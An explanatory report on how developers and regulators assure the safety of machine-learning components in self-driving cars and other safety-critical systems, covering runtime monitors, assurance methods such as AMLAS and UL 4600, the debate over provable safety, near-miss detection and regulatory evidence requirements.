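Suppose the assumption fails once in 10,000 hours, the system stops six minutes later, and *h* is 10<sup>−4</sup> per hour. The added hazard rate is 10<sup>−9</sup>, a tenth of the 10<sup>−8</sup> budget used earlier. But if the monitor misses 1% of failures, and each of those lasts 100 hours before anybody notices, they add another 10<sup>−8</sup>, which is the whole budget. Rare undetected failures can add more risk than all the failures the monitor catches, so developers should prefer assumptions that are easy to check.

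Some assumptions will have no monitor. In the table, for example, nothing checks that pedestrians' appearance changes slowly enough for the labelled samples to reveal a problem in time. The safety case has to list this assumption as a remaining doubt.

The developer might also withdraw permission to operate for only one trip, one city or one software version. For driver assistance, withdrawing permission leaves the driver with an ordinary car, which is fairly safe. A driverless fleet that loses permission all at once could repeat the San Francisco traffic jams, so the safety case must also cover how the cars stop.

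Published practice falls well short of such a scheme. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 works and notes that operators often have no correct labels while a system is running. They instead monitor changes in the inputs or outputs to estimate performance, but this monitoring can't distinguish harmless drift from real novelty.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) identifies a further gap in 44 studies of how organisations put principles such as safety and accountability into practice. The studies include designs for monitors, audit logs and automatic checks that block unsafe updates, but few connect a monitor's signal to a responsible person and to the evidence that a regulator will examine, and few test their designs in realistic use.

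### What the main methods ask about unknown situations

Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. Developers work through six stages, from defining the component's role to deploying it, and produce 34 documents. For unknown situations, they predict how the component will go wrong, log erroneous behaviour, and show that the wider system can tolerate it. This works best for predictable errors. The method also assumes that the safety requirements given to the component are correct, so developers have to justify those elsewhere in the engineering process.

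The team therefore combined AMLAS with the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, which covers hazards in a system that is working as designed. Under that standard, developers search for unknown hazardous scenarios and add any they find to the list of known ones. They then estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet a hazardous scenario they haven't found, and may accept that likelihood if it is small enough. The estimate has the same limits as any estimate drawn from a log of past encounters.

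UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, has a broader scope. It requires a safety case for the whole product but does not prescribe a design or an error rate. It lists many topics that the developer must either address or explain leaving out. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt. For unknown situations, a useful indicator is how often the fleet meets something that surprises its developers. A rise would suggest that their list of hazards was becoming outdated. The indicator counts only surprises that somebody notices, so it can still omit the detector's misses.

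Assurance 2.0, developed by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, focuses on the quality of the reasoning. Developers must actively search for objections until they can justify believing that no credible new information would change the decision. Their evidence must also distinguish a claim from its rivals. SMIRK's shape tests are equally consistent with "the detector rejects novel inputs" and "the detector rejects simple geometric shapes". An assessor applying this test would probably have asked the developers for better evidence or a narrower claim. The method can't show that the search for objections was complete, so someone still has to judge when to stop.

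In a continuously updated safety case, every claim is provisional. Herd and colleagues' CUBICS method estimates success rates separately for each situation, and they propose turning those estimates into contracts between components. A contract states an assumption, such as "it is raining at night", and a guarantee about how well the component works in that situation. The perception system's guarantee can then serve as an assumption for the software that plans the car's path. If new data lower the estimate for rainy nights, engineers can trace which parts of the case depended on it. An unlisted situation has no contract, so a cautious developer could forbid the car from operating in it, provided the car can detect when it is in an unlisted situation.

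Herd and colleagues tested only one component and left linked contracts to future work. They also say that developers currently neither have nor need complete statistical evidence for a whole system. Industrial safety cases combine quantitative evidence for some components with qualitative arguments for the rest.

### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

Some researchers want mathematical proofs that a system is safe, not just a persuasive argument. The blog post *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* offers driving as a realistic example. It claims that proofs could be useful in a narrow case, not that they could solve AI safety in general.

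The example relies on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules. One rule requires a car near a pedestrian to be able to stop at least 50 cm away, even if it accelerates during its reaction time before braking. If the pedestrian is standing still, the distance needed is

$$v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v+a\rho)^2}{2b} + 0.5 \text{ metres},$$

where *v* is the speed, ρ the reaction time, *a* the acceleration and *b* the braking rate. At 25 mph, with half a second to react, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking at 7, it comes to about 17 metres. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4, it comes to about 25 metres. A proof that uses the dry figure is still valid mathematics in the rain, but the car would stop too late.

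Dietterich praised the post for following the usual methods of safety engineering, which he considers good at handling known hazards. But he argued that safety in an open world "cannot be proved". He reasoned that the car's controller can be cautious at the right times only if the perception system estimates its own uncertainty accurately. He considers that problem solved for familiar kinds of input, but unfamiliar input requires internal features that distinguish it from every familiar kind, and he thinks nobody can guarantee that the system has them. He added that the car must also predict how things will move, including toddlers, kangaroos and people on vehicles not yet invented.

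The post's author agreed with this in general but denied that it affected the narrower aim of designing cars that do not *cause* accidents. He compared this aim to writing software free of certain technical flaws, which is worthwhile and achievable even though attackers can still trick an employee into revealing a password.

Another reader also objected to the narrower claim. The post originally said that if everyone else obeyed the rules, cars that followed RSS would *have* accidents only if their sensors were wrong. He said the road might be more slippery than the car estimated, or the software might misread the layout of the road from accurate sensor data. He also thought the rules made unrealistic assumptions about pedestrians. The author changed "have" to "cause" and argued that a responsible car can't be expected to avoid someone who jumps out in front of it.

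This defence is reasonable for the person who jumps out, but it doesn't help with a pedestrian whom the car failed to recognise and could otherwise have avoided. It assumes that perception is correct, and for an open-world system, most of the problem is whether that assumption holds.

Dietterich then suggested calling the field provable safety "modulo assumptions", meaning that the proofs hold only if their assumptions do. He proposed that researchers state those assumptions explicitly and measure progress by how far they can reduce them. The author liked the idea and renamed the post.

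Both of them can accept this wording, though they may still disagree about how much the remaining assumptions matter. Dietterich's impossibility claim is convincing if it means that nobody can prove a useful open-world system safe without making assumptions, but it doesn't rule out strong results that depend on assumptions. For example, the LiDAR safety layer described earlier doesn't need the network to recognise every obstacle. It assumes only that the obstacle is tall enough and isn't moving towards the car, and that the LiDAR and brakes work. This is a much weaker assumption, and it covers many objects that nobody has seen before.

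A commenter on *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* also saw a drawback to shrinking assumptions this way. The commenter expected that simple, provable code placed around a learned driver would either restrict the car too much for it to drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. The author answered that many of the rules need little more than a limit on speed. A similar dispute arose over language models. A filter may miss a harmful answer written in code, but developers can make it reject anything it can't read. The filter would then miss fewer harmful answers but raise more false alarms by rejecting harmless ones.

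### Near misses

If the assumptions may fail at any time, someone has to keep checking them after deployment. Dietterich draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who treats safety as something an organisation must actively control. In her account, the software, the driver, the safety monitor, the team that updates the system and the government regulator form layers of control. Each layer must detect and correct for disturbances.

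Accidents are too rare to guide this process, so Dietterich wants systems to detect near misses. The simplest kind occurs when a car enters the safety margin around a known hazard, for example by passing within 2 metres of a cyclist. A log of distances is enough to detect these near misses.

Other near misses leave no such trace. Suppose a pedestrian sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car passes 2 metres from her and records no problem, although it would have come too close if she had stayed where she was. Dietterich calls this a counterfactual near miss. To detect it, the system has to predict where she would have been without the jump and recognise that she moved because of the car. He lists this as a subject for future research.

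Counting near misses could greatly reduce the hours of driving needed as evidence. If one near miss in 1,000 leads to harm, a limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> harmful events per hour corresponds to 10<sup>−5</sup> near misses per hour. By the rule of three, 300,000 hours without a near miss would support that rate, and a fleet of 1,000 cars could complete them in under two weeks. But the ratio of 1,000 to 1 comes from past experience, and a new kind of hazard may cause harm nearly every time. A near miss with a person the car failed to detect will also be missing from the count unless an independent sensor or a bystander reports it.

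Engineers then need to diagnose and repair the cause of each near miss. If the cause was a new kind of object, they can collect examples and retrain the network. If something hid the pedestrian from the camera in an unexpected way, they may need another sensor. A wholly new hazard may require them to measure something that the original design ignored. For this reason, Dietterich (2025) writes in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that "Design is never finished", and wants organisations to keep the design process "on standby" so that they can reopen it quickly.

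He bases his model of such an organisation on research into groups that handle dangerous technology with few accidents. Their members assume that the system has undiscovered faults, and they treat each anomaly as a symptom of one. They avoid convenient explanations, practise recovering from errors, and in a crisis let whoever understands the problem take charge, regardless of rank. Such an organisation would have investigated why SMIRK's detector rejected the construction worker, even though the overall figure was within its limit.

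Dietterich thinks that budget cuts, layoffs and staff turnover in the team that maintains a system are in many cases a bigger threat than novelty. He cites Leveson's finding that complex systems tend to drift towards greater risk under such pressures. In a small example, SMIRK's research funding was due to end and no partner volunteered to store the 185 gigabytes of images on which its safety case depended, so the team had to negotiate with a national AI organisation to take them. Without the images, nobody could have rechecked the evidence. A safety case could therefore state the size and budget it assumes for the maintenance team, and the planned response if either falls.

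### What regulators require as evidence

Regulators ask manufacturers for a mixture of documents, tests and reports from use that varies by industry. They don't ask for proof that the error rate on unknown inputs has a limit.

For automated vehicles, the European Union's 2022 rules require the manufacturer to explain its safety concept and submit to an audit of its safety management. Authorities also check whether any simulations are credible and test the vehicle on a track and on the road. After approval, the manufacturer must report safety-relevant events. The UN regulation adopted in June 2026 is similar and makes a safety case part of the evidence. In the United States, manufacturers have traditionally certified their own cars, and NHTSA investigates when complaints or crashes suggest a defect, as it did with Tesla and Honda.

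Aviation regulators examine the development process closely before approval. The FAA's existing guidance has the difficulty with learned components described earlier. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has tried to address this with machine learning guidance, including a 2024 concept paper. The agency asks applicants to define the conditions in which the learned component should work, show that the data cover them, and monitor whether inputs stay within them during operation. The 2024 paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, so the safety case still relies partly on a human.

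In the United States, a manufacturer that intends to change its medical software after approval can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one, and what new risks it might bring. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This suits a hospital that needs a threshold adjusted for a new scanner. It is less useful for a new disease, because the manufacturer can't easily plan a change for something nobody has foreseen. European medical-device law requires manufacturers to collect and review evidence for as long as a device is in use.

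The EU AI Act adds general duties for systems it classes as high-risk. According to Nirujan and colleagues, the main ones are risk management, continuous logging, robustness to unexpected inputs or conditions, and meaningful human oversight. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as software that selects job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws. For cars and aircraft, the Act mostly leaves the details to legislation specific to those industries.

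The Act sets no maximum error rate. Article 15 requires providers to declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 72 requires them to monitor its performance after sale. A hospital could therefore receive an accuracy figure that is correct for known diseases but doesn't show how often the detector will miss a new one. Evidence of that would have to come from monitoring after the new disease had appeared.
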